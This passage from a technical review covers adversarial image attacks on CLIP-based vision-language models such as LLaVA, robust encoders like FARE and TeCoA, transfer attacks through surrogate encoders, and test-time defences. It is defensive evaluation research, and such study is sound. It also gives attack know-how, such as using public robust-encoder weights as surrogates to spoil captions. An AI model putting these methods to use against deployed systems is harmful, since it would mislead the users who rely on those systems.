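These results bear on transfer attacks only indirectly. The attacker had the victim's weights, which a transfer attacker lacks, and optimised the victim's output directly, without an image target or a caption target. The attack's failures are encouraging given that much access, but making a model output an exact string is also harder than making it describe a dog. An encoder that prevents every exact-string attack could still let a transferred image make the model mention a dog.

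### Why a stable embedding helps against either target

Let u be the embedding of the original picture, u′ that of the altered picture and v that of the target, all scaled to length one. The attack's gain in similarity is

|u′ · v − u · v| = |(u′ − u) · v| ≤ ‖u′ − u‖

so it can never exceed the distance the picture's embedding has moved. The target v may come from a picture or a caption. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a similar bound for captions and for embeddings of any length, and their proof works equally well for target pictures.

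In the 2023 experiment, the caption-target attack raised the similarity on CLIP ViT-B/32 from 0.142 to 0.570, which requires the embedding to move by at least 0.43 on average. An encoder that kept the embedding of every altered picture within 0.1 of the original's would limit the gain to 0.1 for any target. But the two kinds of attack may need different amounts of movement. In the four-axis model, the boat photo moves by 0.46 in the caption-target attack and by 0.83 in the image-target attack, so a defence that limited movement to 0.6 would interrupt only the image-target attack.

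Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far real embeddings moved, using 500 ImageNet pictures and a limit of 4. The table gives the average squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered picture.

| Encoder | Unaltered picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings were far from CLIP's even before any attack. This helps explain why LLaVA, whose other components were trained on CLIP's embeddings, produced worse captions with TeCoA. TeCoA also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, whereas LLaVA uses unnormalised embeddings.

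The bound covers only the global embedding, but LLaVA takes patch tokens as input. FARE's loss uses only the class token, yet LLaVA became much more robust with the FARE encoder, and including all the tokens in the loss gave no improvement in early experiments. So stability in the class token seems to carry over to the patch tokens to some extent. None of these tests used an attack that matches an image's patch tokens to those of a target image.

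### The cost on ordinary pictures

An encoder that responds less to small changes can also miss small differences that matter. On 13 datasets not used in training, the original CLIP correctly labelled 73.1% of unaltered pictures, compared with 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA, both trained at 4. The loss varied widely between datasets. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA. For identifying car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA.

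The order reversed on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA had used in training. TeCoA scored 75.2% on unaltered pictures and 44.3% under attack at a limit of 4, while FARE scored 70.4% and 33.3%. Training with text gives the most protection to the categories named in that text and distorts the others.

Malik and colleagues also found that FARE made LLaVA more sensitive to fog. As simulated fog went from mild to severe, LLaVA's caption score fell by 84% with FARE, compared with 14% with the original CLIP.

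They reduced the trade-off by training LLaVA to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained on billions of web images. At a limit of 4, their best version scored 76.6 on captions, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On unaltered images, it scored 110.4 to FARE's 117.3. The large-scale training used CLIP's text encoder for its labels, so TeCoA's weaknesses may come more from its small set of labels and short training than from its use of text. A robust encoder offers little protection when paired with a weak one. When they gave LLaVA both their encoder and the original CLIP, the caption score under a somewhat weaker attack fell from 93.2 to 18.1.

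### Images transferred to robust encoders

In a first transfer test, Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, another model that contains CLIP, and gave them to LLaVA. With the original CLIP, LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5. With the encoders trained at 4, the score was 93.5 for TeCoA and 108.8 for FARE, no lower than on unaltered pictures.

Malik and colleagues also used robust encoders to make attack images. The next table shows LLaVA's caption scores at a perturbation limit of 8. A lower score means a more damaging attack.

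| Encoder used to make the images | Victim with original CLIP | Victim with FARE | Victim with Robust-LLaVA's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 126.5 | 117.3 | 110.4 |
| Original CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 104.6 |
| Robust-LLaVA's encoder | 113.8 | 100.2 | 46.6 |

Robust encoders can be better surrogates as well as harder to attack. Adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected the robust encoders, but images made on FARE did serious damage to ordinary CLIP. Similarly, when Mei and colleagues replaced CLIP with FARE as the surrogate for VEAttack, the attack's success rate at disrupting text search on ALBEF, an unrelated vision-language model, rose from 16.6% to 35.4%.

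FARE's weights are public, so if a developer installs the published encoder, attackers can get an exact copy of it, as they can with the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA. An attack using such a copy cut the caption score from 117.3 to 19.1. Testing only with attack images made using ordinary CLIP would not detect this weakness.

A harder test by Malik and colleagues used six surrogates, 100 pictures and a perturbation limit of 16. LLaVA named the main object correctly 10 to 12 percentage points more often with their encoders than with the closest robust alternative. But all these transfer attacks tried only to cause wrong answers, not to pull an image toward a chosen picture or caption.

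### Defences that correct the picture on arrival

Test-time defences correct each picture as it arrives, without retraining the encoder. TTC (test-time counterattack) adds a small change to the picture that moves its embedding away from where the attack put it. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to detect the attack first. They average the shift that attacks cause inside CLIP, then edit one layer so that a similar shift produces a strong signal. If the signal passes a threshold, the defence moves the picture's embedding away from its current position, then steers the picture's activations back toward those of ordinary pictures.

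Unusually, the study reports text-based and picture-based attacks separately. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 4, first under PGD and then under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. ET3 is another test-time defence.

| Attack | No defence | TTC | ET3 | Backdoor as Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 63.9% | 40.9% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Push away from correct caption | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.7% / 0.3% | 3.3% / 0.9% | 34.6% / 35.1% |
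| Pull toward wrong caption | 0.0% / 0.0% | 25.4% / 6.2% | 24.5% / 2.3% | 36.1% / 36.9% |
| Push away from original picture | 0.1% / 0.0% | 10.2% / 1.6% | 15.9% / 8.5% | 42.4% / 40.0% |

Under PGD, TTC was about nine times as accurate against one text-based attack as against the other, and its accuracy against the picture-based attack lay between the two. A single figure for "robust accuracy" would hide these differences. The probe did about as well against the picture-based attack as against the two text-based ones, even though Wang and colleagues built it from attacks on text labels. Protection can therefore carry over from one objective to another, but the results for TTC and ET3 show that its strength may vary a great deal.

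Wang and colleagues also ran an attack designed to evade the probe, unlike those in the table. At a limit of 1, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports the same types of attack on a FARE encoder. Its accuracy was 48.0% on unaltered images and stayed at 46% to 47% under every attack. These scores are surprisingly high, since Schlarmann and colleagues, with full access to their FARE encoder, cut its accuracy from 70.4% to 33.3% at the same limit. The attack images were probably made using ordinary CLIP, which would make this a transfer test that FARE passed for both text-based and image-based objectives.

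The image-based attack in these tables only pushes an image away from the original, without a target image. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks with target images on LLaVA, running M-Attack and FOA-Attack on 100 images with a perturbation limit of 16. They scored how well the captions kept the original meaning, on a scale where the undefended model scores 100 on unaltered images.

| Defence | Unaltered | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
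|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| TTC | 84.4 | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| ET3 | 87.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| Backdoor as Probe | 99.9 | 24.6 | 23.6 |

The best defence recovered only about 5% of the performance lost to the attacks, and ET3 made the captions slightly worse. Judging by the classification results alone, one would have expected much more protection. The image target may not be the reason for the difference, because the task was different and the limit on pixel changes was four times as high as in the classification tests. The probe's correction can change each pixel value by at most 4, which may be too little to undo a change of 16.

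### Testing a defence against both targets

Much of the published work tests a defence against only one kind of target, which does not show that the defence stops the other. *Backdoor as Probe* has an image target but no matching caption target on LLaVA, and Freiberger and colleagues tested narrowing the modality gap only against images fitted to captions. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), another test-time defence, defines its attack by the error over text labels. That is a natural choice for a classifier, but it provides little evidence about a chat model attacked with a target image.

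A proper test would attack the same defended model with both kinds of target under matched conditions. If only the image-target attack used crops and several surrogates, the defence might seem to stop caption targets only because the caption attack was weak. A separate run should add patch matching, since it is the part of an image-target attack that FARE's bound does not cover.

The surrogates should include ordinary CLIP, the defended encoder itself and at least one other robust encoder. For a test-time defence, the attacker should know about the correction and try to get around it. Limits of 8 and 16 matter as much as 4, because most attacks that succeed on commercial models use 16.

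Tests of defences also need to count the attack's full successes separately from other wrong answers. A defence that changes the model's answer from "a dog" to "a blurry shape" has stopped the targeted attack, but the model still doesn't identify the boat in the picture. Both figures should be reported with accuracy on unaltered pictures, because an encoder that ignored its input would resist every target.
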